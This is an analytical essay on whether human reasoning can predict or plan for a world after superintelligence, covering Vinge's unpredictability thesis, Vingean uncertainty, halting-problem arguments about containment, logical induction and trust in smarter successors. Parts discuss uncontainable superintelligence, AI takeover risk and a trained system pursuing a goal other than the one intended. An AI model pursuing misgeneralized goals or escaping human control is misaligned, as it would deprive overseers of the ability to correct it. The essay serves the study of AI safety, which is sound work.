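# Whether human reasoning can usefully plan for a post-singularity future

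## What does it mean to say that nobody can see past the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when superintelligence arrives and begins to drive events. A superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. It might be a computer program, a network, or a group of people working very closely with machines. Many writers on the subject also claim that people living before the singularity cannot find out anything useful about the world after it, no matter how much thought or research they do. This claim, the unpredictability thesis, is much stronger than the claim that nobody knows much about such a world at present.

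The question has become practical. AI systems now write working software and prove mathematical theorems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considers an AI takeover a serious risk.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's wall

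The term "singularity" is older than the argument that nobody can see past it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical change. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam does not mention superhuman machines in this recollection.

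The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. His argument doesn't address the limits of prediction. If anything, the proviso about docility suggests that people can reason about what follows the explosion, since it states a condition for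 events going well afterward.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the unpredictability thesis through a rejected story. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), in which experimenters raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. The natural sequel would have raised a human's intelligence in a similar way. By his own account, Vinge once tried something of the kind, but John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it because, he said, neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can write a chimpanzee with a human mind because the author has one, but cannot think up the remarks and plans of a far cleverer character.

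*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, turned the writer's difficulty into a claim about history. Vinge argued by analogy that change would be very fast. Animals solve new problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, because each solution has to be tested in the world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such tests faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

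Speed alone would not stop people from foreseeing what comes after the singularity, though. Vinge separated weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit the problem, and Vinge doubted that ideas of good and evil based on separate, stable minds would still fit. Vinge wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Two years later he told *Wired* that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable", in an interview kept in Elon University's database of predictions.

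Yet Vinge also gave advice in the 1993 essay. He wrote that people are the initiators and are free to set the initial conditions, although the right choice may not be obvious. He had hoped that joining human and machine intelligence would be clearly safer than building machines alone, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure. Someone who took the wall literally could not have compared the safety of the two routes, because that comparison depends on what happens after the singularity.

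### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get critics to examine the idea properly. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were keenly interested in radical technology.

In his comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that people had used "singularity" to mean very fast technological change (which he called "verticality"), the creation of superintelligence, or unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. If change became very fast and superintelligence arrived, but prediction still worked to some extent, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had misjudged. Bostrom thought this choice was purely verbal,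 but worth settling so that people do not talk past each other. It is more convenient to call the event a singularity, since that leaves prediction open as a question of fact. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, similarly leaves prediction out of its definition, which is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

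Can there be very fast change without unpredictability? A simple growth model suggests so. Suppose that knowledge X grows at a rate that depends on how much of it there already is:

dX/dt = g·X^φ

Here g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly knowledge breeds more knowledge. Sandberg discusses models of this form. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite for ever. If φ is greater than 1, X goes to infinity at a definite date, and solving the equation gives that date as

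t* = 1 / [(φ − 1)·g·X₀^(φ−1)]

where X₀ is the stock of knowledge today. With φ = 2, X₀ = 1 and g = 0.02 a year, the blow-up comes after 50 years. Change could hardly be faster, and yet anyone can compute the whole path in advance. Real quantities do not become infinite, of course. Sandberg's reading is that some factor missing from the model may take over near that date, in which case the equation gives warning of a new regime without describing it.

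This is close to what Vinge meant by the metaphor. In his replies to the symposium, he explained a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not suggest that anything becomes infinite. Because description is still possible on this account, the metaphor supports the unpredictability thesis less than it first seems to.

Superintelligence need not make the future unpredictable either. For example, Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would spread into space in a roughly spherical wave at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent agents competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning. He thought the values of its creators might allow more detailed predictions. Any of these predictions could be wrong, but a critic has to answer the reasons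 given for them, not just point to the gap in intelligence. Bostrom (2009) later wrote in a short handbook entry, *The Future of Humanity*, that the outer shape of such an expansion might be simple and predictable, while any lives and experiences inside it would depend on initial conditions and on how things developed from there.

Superintelligence might also arrive without a sudden break. Another commentator, Max More, expected a "surge" with continuous effects on the world, because he thought a superintelligence would need money, collaborators and time for physical experiments.

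Sandberg had his own way of dividing up the meanings of "singularity", which the writer Damien Broderick passed on to the symposium. In the Transcension, people turn into something wholly different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when an S-shaped curve of progress stops accelerating and begins to level off. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what is going on. The Inflexion Point is hard to reconcile with the view that a singularity must hide what comes after it. On an S-curve, the distant future is in one respect easier to predict than the middle, because growth settles towards a ceiling whatever the details. By 2009 Sandberg had collected nine meanings of the word from the literature, and only one of them was about prediction.

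### A wall or a fog

Bostrom also considered what the unpredictability thesis would mean for action. People who know little about the world after the singularity can still try to learn more. The thesis is a much more radical scepticism, and people who accepted it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate what their present actions would lead to. This does not refute the thesis, since a claim can be both true and paralysing, but it shows how much a believer has to give up, including warnings as well as hopes. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, but a person who holds the full thesis has no grounds for thinking extinction more likely after one course of action than after another.

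Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might make the future harder to foresee, but he denied that there was a sharp limit to how far we can see. In his view, vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He argued partly that human thinking is general enough to grasp minds quite unlike our own. He also noted that Vinge himself admitted to enjoying thinking about what things would be like after the singularity. Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had done harm, because some of Vinge's admirers now rebuked anyone who tried to look. Sandberg had complained of the same thing, and compared it to the way believers end an inquiry by invoking the will of God.

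If the singularity is like a wall, trying to predict what lies beyond it is a waste of effort. If it is like a fog, we can make out the broad features of the future before the details, and better forecasting methods help a little.

Vinge conceded a good deal to Hanson. He separated a mild claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than past progress, from the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He still thought the mild claim very credible. He had an intuition for the strong one, but admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He had even come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a human being but draws on extraordinarily good intuition. He also wrote that if the transition turned out to be slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like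 would be a matter of life and death.

That September Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that descendants with another billion years of technology are hard to imagine, but Vinge seemed to expect as much change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By 2005 Vinge was describing what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is a milder claim than "unknowable".

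The strong version persisted. *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes it as the view that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that those of other technologies are not. The entry notes that this view still allows some predictions.

In the same 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, a transition lasting years, with a hard one that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He thought rational planning for a hard takeoff might well be impossible, but he urged his audience to try for a soft one and to favour public research on amplifying human intelligence as a way of keeping thoughtful people involved. A hard takeoff would leave no time to correct mistakes along the way, so what people do beforehand matters more. By then Vinge was recommending some present actions over others because of where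 they might lead, which the strong claim rules out.

### What a planner needs to know

People who argue about whether the future is predictable often want different things from a prediction. Take the disposal of nuclear waste, one of the policies with a long time horizon that Bostrom (2009), in a longer essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, mentions. A planner might ask for:

- a detailed forecast, such as who will live above the site in ten thousand years and what language they will speak;
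- a probability for a broad outcome, such as the chance that people there will still have records of what lies below;
- a constraint, meaning a statement that rules out a class of outcomes, or makes it unlikely, without naming the one that will occur;
- a ranking of the actions open to people now.

Nobody can forecast exactly what will happen after the singularity, and any probabilities will be rough, but it is easier to find constraints on what could happen. For example, plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about three quarters of what people bury will remain after 10,000 years unless somebody interferes with it. Engineers can use that fact and some geology to rank deep burial in stable rock above a shed on the surface. Campbell's objection to Vinge's story applies to forecasts, because a novelist has to know exactly what a superhuman character would say and do, which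 a planner usually doesn't need to know.

Bostrom argues in the essay that predictability comes in degrees. The future is somewhat predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have some basis for criticising one probability distribution as less reasonable than another. Predictability also does not always decrease as we look further ahead. For example, we may be unable to predict where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, although she will certainly have arrived after five hours.

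A little arithmetic shows why a ranking can survive so much ignorance. Write P(o | A) for the probability of outcome o if people take action A, and V(o) for how good that outcome would be. The expected advantage of A over B is

Σ [P(o | A) − P(o | B)]·V(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Anything equally likely under both actions drops out, so a planner needs to know only about the differences that the choice makes. The formula also shows where constraints can fall short. The speed of light limits what happens whichever action people take, so it sets some terms to zero and does not by itself favour A or B. In these terms the unpredictability thesis, at full strength, is the claim that nobody can have grounds for believing in any such difference on the far side of the singularity.

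Useful planning is reasoning that justifies preferring one present action to another because of its effects after the singularity. This excludes lucky guesses and actions that people should take anyway for their near-term benefits. Forecasts, probabilities and constraints are useful to the extent that they help justify such a preference.

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology in 2001, called predictability irrelevant and recommended learning from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that adapt. Bostrom replied that all three depend on prediction. Lessons from the past help only if they will still apply, and choosing an institution because it will adapt well means predicting how it will behave. These predictions are among the most doubtful if a singularity is coming.

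The people doing the planning also have limits. In the 1950s, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected to theories of choice that assume people know every option, work out every consequence and pick the best. Real people have limited time, memory and ability to calculate. Simon called reasoning within these limits bounded rationality, and observed that people often manage by "satisficing", which means searching only until they find an option that is good enough. Useful planning likewise requires only a justified preference for one action over another, not the best possible action.

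A bounded reasoner can know every relevant fact and still miss what follows from them. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the 1998 symposium an example. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Some of what people don't know about a world with superintelligence may likewise follow from things they already know, and they could work it out beforehand.

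## Can a weaker mind predict anything about a stronger one?

The best-known argument for the unpredictability thesis starts from the gap in ability itself. steven0461 gives it briefly in the wiki entry on the event horizon thesis. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who could predict a superintelligence's every move could make the same moves, and would therefore be as capable as the superintelligence.
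2. No human being is as capable as a superintelligence.
3. So no human being can predict a superintelligence's every move.

Chess makes the first premise plausible. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

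A reader of that entry objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The first premise therefore has to be about prediction in the time available, which makes Vinge's principle a claim about bounded reasoners.

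The conclusion is also much narrower than the unpredictability thesis. A weak player who cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves can still predict some, such as a checkmate when one is available. The argument also does not concern how the game will end.

### Moves and results

The stronger a chess program is, the less sure a weak player can be of its next move, but the more sure of the game's result. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what its actions will bring about. Similarly, if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can forecast the room's temperature this evening without knowing when the heating will come on. The timing depends on the weather and how many guests arrive, but the heating corrects for whatever pushes the temperature away from the target.

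A thought experiment shows that your belief about who will win a game contains more than your beliefs about the moves. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, it has 20 legal moves, and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Now suppose a machine replaces Deep Blue and picks its moves at random, using your forecast of Deep Blue as the odds. At every turn, your forecast is the same for both opponents. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. If Deep Blue left its queen where you could take it, you would look for a trap, whereas you would just take the random player's queen.

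Shrinking the game to a single turn shows where the difference comes from. Say that one of the 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose, and that you cannot work out which is which. For each move m, you think there is a 5% chance that m is the winning move. You also think that Deep Blue will find the winning move, whichever it is. So its chance of winning is

Σ P(m wins)·P(Deep Blue plays m, if m wins) = 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1

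The random player's choice has nothing to do with which move wins, so its chance is

20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05

A chess player can be unsure which moves Deep Blue will make, yet expect it to beat her more often than would a machine that picks moves at random according to the probabilities she gives Deep Blue's moves. She can reasonably hold both beliefs, but only because she can't work out every consequence of the rules of chess. If she could, she would know the winning move and predict that Deep Blue would play it, so the machine would play as well as Deep Blue. The same is true of whole games. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the moves determine who wins, so someone who had calculated the probability of every possible game would have to give Deep Blue and the machine the same chance of winning.

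Standard theories of knowledge and probability cannot describe a weaker mind predicting a stronger one, because they assume that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a report from the research institute SRI, illustrates the absurdity of this assumption with two chess programs about to start a game. Because one of them knows the rules, it also "knows" whether White can force a win, so the two agree that there is no reason to play.

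Chess players have a formula for predicting results without predicting moves. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that rises and falls with their results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. A spectator who does not know how the pieces move can use the formula, and the forecast gets sharper as the gap widens, which is the opposite of what the image of a wall suggests. The ratings rest on a long record of games under fixed rules, however, and nobody has such a record for minds that do not exist yet.

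### What the inference needs

To predict a result from an agent's far greater capability, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal and the rules of the domain, and the agent has to be effective in that domain. All three conditions hold in chess, but many other situations lack at least one.

In some domains extra intelligence makes no difference. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if both sides play properly, so a careful child can draw with a superintelligence. The child can also predict many of its moves, such as blocking a row of two. Draughts is a far harder game, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it is also a draw with perfect play. Intelligence doesn't help much at a fair roulette wheel either, and chaotic systems such as the weather limit how far ahead any predictor can see. These cases show that greater ability doesn't always bring greater success, but they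 do not support the unpredictability thesis, because people can say in advance what a stronger mind will fail to do.

Not knowing the goal is a more serious problem. Suppose you are only 60% sure that your opponent is playing ordinary chess, and think it may instead be playing the variant where players try to lose all their pieces. If it is 800 points stronger than you, your estimate of its chance of winning at ordinary chess is about 0.6 × 0.99, or 0.594. Another 400 points of strength raises that only to 0.599. A forecast of the result can be no better than the forecaster's knowledge of the goal, however capable the agent is.

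Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argue that appeals to a known goal beg the question. They consider three things an AI system's goal could be. It could be just a summary of how the system tends to behave, but then nobody can know the goal before knowing the behaviour. It could be something the system learned in training, but then its makers may be wrong about what it learned. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. When it is released into the world with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Finally, the goal could be written directly into the system. They agree that this would solve the problem, but regard it as a fantasy for the kinds of system that people actually build.

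Past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour. Elo ratings, for example, use a chess player's past results to predict future ones. But evidence from one setting can mislead in another, and a singularity would be a drastic change of setting. A forecaster who does not know a stronger mind's goal can still make some predictions, because agents with very different goals may seek the same means, such as resources. However, people are confident in their predictions about Deep Blue largely because its programmers built it to win at chess, and nobody can assume that a trained system has the goal its developers intended.

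The inference is weakest in open domains, where nobody can list the rules. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cite an experiment described by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial, selection and variation, was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it made a makeshift radio, in which the tracks on the circuit board picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have found this solution.

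Deep Blue's next move is always a legal one, so even a beginner can list every possibility. But an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, an option nobody had listed. Some writers on AI alignment call an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its options in their minds. It is still reasonable to predict that such an agent will probably get what it is after, and that prediction may even become safer, since the agent has more ways to succeed. Predictions that it can't do something become much less safe, unless they rest on more than a failure to think of a way.

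A forecast based on a mind's goals is also of limited use for planning, because it covers only what those goals are about. You can predict that Deep Blue will checkmate you without being able to predict where the pawns will stand at the end. The pawns' final positions don't matter to chess players, but if a superintelligence runs the world, its goal may leave open details that people care about.

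### What no program can decide

Some writers have looked for a firmer limit in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop forever if H predicted that it would halt, and halt if H predicted that it would loop forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

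Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this from halting to nearly every other property of a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly determine, for all programs, which ones have it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these ideas to AI safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They imagined a checker that determines whether running any given program on any given input will harm people. Then they described a program that runs another program, T, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful once T finishes. This program harms people if and only if T halts, so a checker that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Because a superintelligence could presumably run any program, they concluded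 that nobody can guarantee its containment. The 2021 journal version uses the phrase "total containment". They also inferred from Rice's theorem that people might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence had arrived.

The proof rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but it leaves open proofs about particular programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet people still make reliable calculators. Engineers write programs so that they can show what the programs do, rather than picking programs at random and then trying to find out.

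Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard containment would be, but the example now supports the other side. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all simple computing machines with a given number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known five-state machine halted after 47,176,870 steps, and people believed that about 40 others would run forever but had not been able to prove it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished proving what every five-state machine does. Its computer-checked proof confirmed that the best known machine was the busy beaver. The collaborators did not need a general method because they could use different arguments for different machines.

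*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that are safe by construction. The paper also proposes adding a filter to any system that is guaranteed to halt. The filter runs a "judge" program on each output and replaces bad outputs with a harmless default. The researchers acknowledge that somebody still has to solve the difficult problem of writing a judge that captures what people value.

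Alfonseca and colleagues argued that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should, cannot support proposals of this kind. They accepted that it works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, but thought it could not work for a machine meant to end epidemics and poverty, because such a machine has to take in the state of the whole world. They are partly right about such a machine, since a proof about a program is only as reliable as the description of the world it uses, and the evolved radio shows how such descriptions fail. This difficulty is a practical one, however, and does not follow from the halting problem.

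People can also prove things about powerful systems. An interpreter can run any program, but an engineer can still prove that it never writes outside its own block of memory, because this depends on the interpreter and not on the program it runs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's suggestion that, strictly speaking, people can show safety only for systems that cannot run every possible program therefore seems too strong.

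Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to the use of Rice's theorem, which covers only properties that any two programs with the same outputs must share. Intelligence may not be such a property, since people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to give each answer, even if the answers had been the same. A program can also leak a secret without printing it, by briefly writing it into memory that somebody else can read. Fox leaves open whether such traits are decidable in general, although he suspects that containment is undecidable anyway. His objection applies mainly to the claim that people could not recognise a superintelligence, because the argument about harm relies directly on the halting problem and does not need Rice's theorem.

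These results also apply to the stronger mind, so we can predict that no superintelligence will have a procedure that determines, for every program, whether it halts. People have used the theorem behind this prediction to argue that superintelligence is unpredictable. Fox lists solving the halting problem among the few things he expects no machine ever to do, along with breaking the laws of physics. The prediction depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute anything that a physical process can. Nobody has proved the thesis, but physicists know of no process that violates it.

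Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proof from the halting problem is too general to show much, and offer their own argument. No intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before it deliberates, because the decision depends on weighing the reasons. If people had a fairly simple method for proving that an agent would act safely, the agent could use it on itself and know the outcome before deliberating, so no such method can exist.

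The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing that an action will fall within some class to knowing the result of deliberation. A chess program could contain a proof that it only makes legal moves, and it would still have to search for a good one. A person choosing a present for a friend knows for certain that it will not be a stolen car, but still has to think about what to buy. The argument rules out a shortcut to the decision itself, but not knowledge of constraints on that decision. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that it does not rule out merely probable predictions either.

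They doubt that probable predictions are good enough when human survival is at stake. They also cite the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must match its structure. On that reading, whatever controlled a superintelligence would be about as complex and as much in need of control. But how much a controller has to represent depends on what it has to control. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room full of people while representing almost nothing about them. Their demand for a known margin of error is harder to meet, since nobody knows how to find one for a superintelligence.

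### Sound beliefs about computations nobody has run

If proof is often out of reach, a weaker mind has to rely on probabilities, but ordinary probability theory does not provide the kind it needs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the definition of π alone. The laws of probability require whatever a statement implies to be at least as probable as the statement itself, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not computed the digit might reasonably give the claim a probability of 10%, but the theory counts this as a mistake.

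Uncertainty about the digit is logical, because thinking alone can resolve it, unlike empirical uncertainty about how a coin has landed. A weak player's uncertainty about Deep Blue's next move is also logical if the player has a copy of the program but no time to run it.

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process proves one theorem after another, while traders look for patterns and buy or sell accordingly. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. The main result is that a computer program can meet this standard.

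Many good habits of reasoning follow from this one requirement:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 every time, and the profits would have no limit.
- Beliefs run ahead of proof. Suppose that some quick program produces an endless series of statements, all of which are provable. A trader could buy each one whenever it was cheap and wait for the proof. So the prices have to approach $1, even if the proofs would take vastly longer to find.
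- Where no quick method can find a pattern, the reasoner falls back on frequencies. If the late digits of π look random to every trader, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends towards 10 cents.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares predicting whether mathematical statements are true before proving them to the way G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

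Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor, given a series of programs that all halt, learns to expect each new one to halt. Given a series of programs that never halt, it learns not to expect them to halt within any reasonable time. No procedure can solve the halting problem with certainty in every case, but a reasoner can still have accurate beliefs about large classes of programs without running them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure how likely a statement is to have a proof, and some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares in every possible world consistent with the theorems proved so far, which keeps the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1.

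All this shows that someone can have justified beliefs about a computation without being able to carry it out. But no one could use this method to predict the singularity. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes resources, has no way to select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, which may be very long. It also learns from a steady stream of proofs that show which of its earlier probability estimates were wrong, and people will have no such stream of past singularities to learn from. At best they can treat a singularity as another case of something they have seen often, such as competition or the growth of knowledge, and their predictions will be reliable only if the comparison is good.

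### Trusting a more capable successor

An AI system that designs a smarter one is the weaker mind. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about agents smarter than oneself Vingean reflection, and they consider it critical for a machine that improves itself, because everything afterwards depends on whether the first version judged its successor correctly. The first version cannot check the successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It has to establish a general claim, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe", without knowing what those actions are.

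Suppose that the designer insists on a proof. It reasons in some formal system T, and builds a successor that acts only after it has proved, also in T, that the action is safe. The designer would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons in the same way, and that the successor's conclusions are therefore true. To do so, it has to prove within T, for every statement φ, that

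if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that if a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for a given statement φ, then T can already prove φ. If T could prove this principle for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. A designer can avoid it by giving an AI's successor a weaker system than the AI's own, since a suitably stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires.

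In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions for toy models, and noted that many of the same difficulties reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Logical induction later solved part of the problem. If a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above p, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about p. It can therefore rely on its later probabilities without proving that its later reasoning is sound.

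A reasoner can't always trust its future self if it knows its exact future probabilities. Take the statement "my future probability for this statement will be less than p". If the reasoner learned that its future probability would be above p, it would know that the statement was false and should not defer to its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by letting the reasoner learn its future probabilities only approximately.

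These theorems leave much unsolved. The future self they describe is the same program after more time to think, but a successor may have a different design and different goals. They concern beliefs about mathematics, and a designer also needs assurance about actions in the physical world. They also hold only in the long run, but the designer may get a single chance to decide whether to switch the successor on. People often trust experts who know more than they do because the experts have a track record or because an answer can be easier to check than to find, but the first superintelligence would have no track record as a superintelligence.

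All of this work also assumes that the reasoner has a language that can express whatever it is unsure about. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language. If no sentence describes something important, the inductor doesn't have even a vague belief about it.

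## Could such a future be beyond human understanding?

A dog can learn when its owner comes home, but no training will teach it what an electron is. Some philosophers think people are in the dog's position regarding certain truths about the world. If they are right, a world run by superintelligence might depend on things that human language cannot describe.

The linguist Noam Chomsky separated problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which people could never solve. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, called this limit on human understanding "epistemic boundedness", but its usual name, cognitive closure, comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. By his 1989 definition, a type of mind is closed to a property of the world if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. McGinn believes that humans are closed to the link between brain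 and consciousness, and to the truth about free will, the self and meaning. He thinks each of these has an ordinary scientific explanation that human brains cannot find. People explain things by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws that connect the parts, and he thinks nobody can explain consciousness that way.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) explain what must be true for something to be beyond human understanding. The obstacle must lie in the mind, which rules out the edge of the visible universe, because a far cleverer observer in the same place could not see past it either. The obstacle must also hold in principle, not just for lack of time or money, and it must be complete, so that the mind cannot produce a true description at all. Much of what people don't know about the singularity does not meet these conditions. Not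 knowing which company will build the first superintelligence is ordinary ignorance, and if some events are truly random, a superintelligence could not predict them either.

### From other animals to people

Humans evolved from animals with narrow minds, so it would be surprising if human minds had no limits. The comparison with dogs does not show where those limits are. The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, tries to say more by considering the brain's energy use. Brain tissue uses more energy for its weight than any other organ except the heart and liver. Natural selection should therefore have left people with little more thinking power than they needed to survive in the forests and savannas of Africa. If a complete science needs some mental ability that did not help anyone survive there, people probably lack it.

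One objection is that people discovered quantum mechanics even though it was no use to their ancestors on the savanna. Wolpert explains this by comparing language, writing and computers to artificial limbs for the mind. Each helps people make better tools, and together they have greatly extended a few original abilities. He doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next case will have some feature if all n cases so far have had it:

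P = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Other species' inability to understand the whole of physical reality is a poor basis for estimating whether humans can. If there have been a billion other species, extrapolating from them gives humans about one chance in a billion of being the exception. The same calculation would have given humans almost no chance of writing down a mathematical proof, which no other species has done. Extrapolation works only when the next case resembles the earlier ones, and humans plainly differ from other species in abstract thought.

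### Is mathematics too narrow?

Wolpert has a more original argument, about the form of human thought. Every statement in mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite list of such strings. Physical theories are stated in mathematics, so they have the same form, and so does human conversation. Wolpert argues that it would be very lucky if a tool people developed for conversation could describe all of reality. The success of mathematics so far doesn't show that it can, because an ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might be just as impressed by how well they describe it.

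A single-celled paramecium cannot understand the answers to our questions or even form the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires ideas that are just as basic but that people can never form. He sets aside known limits such as the halting problem, because people who can prove they lack some knowledge can at least conceive of having it.

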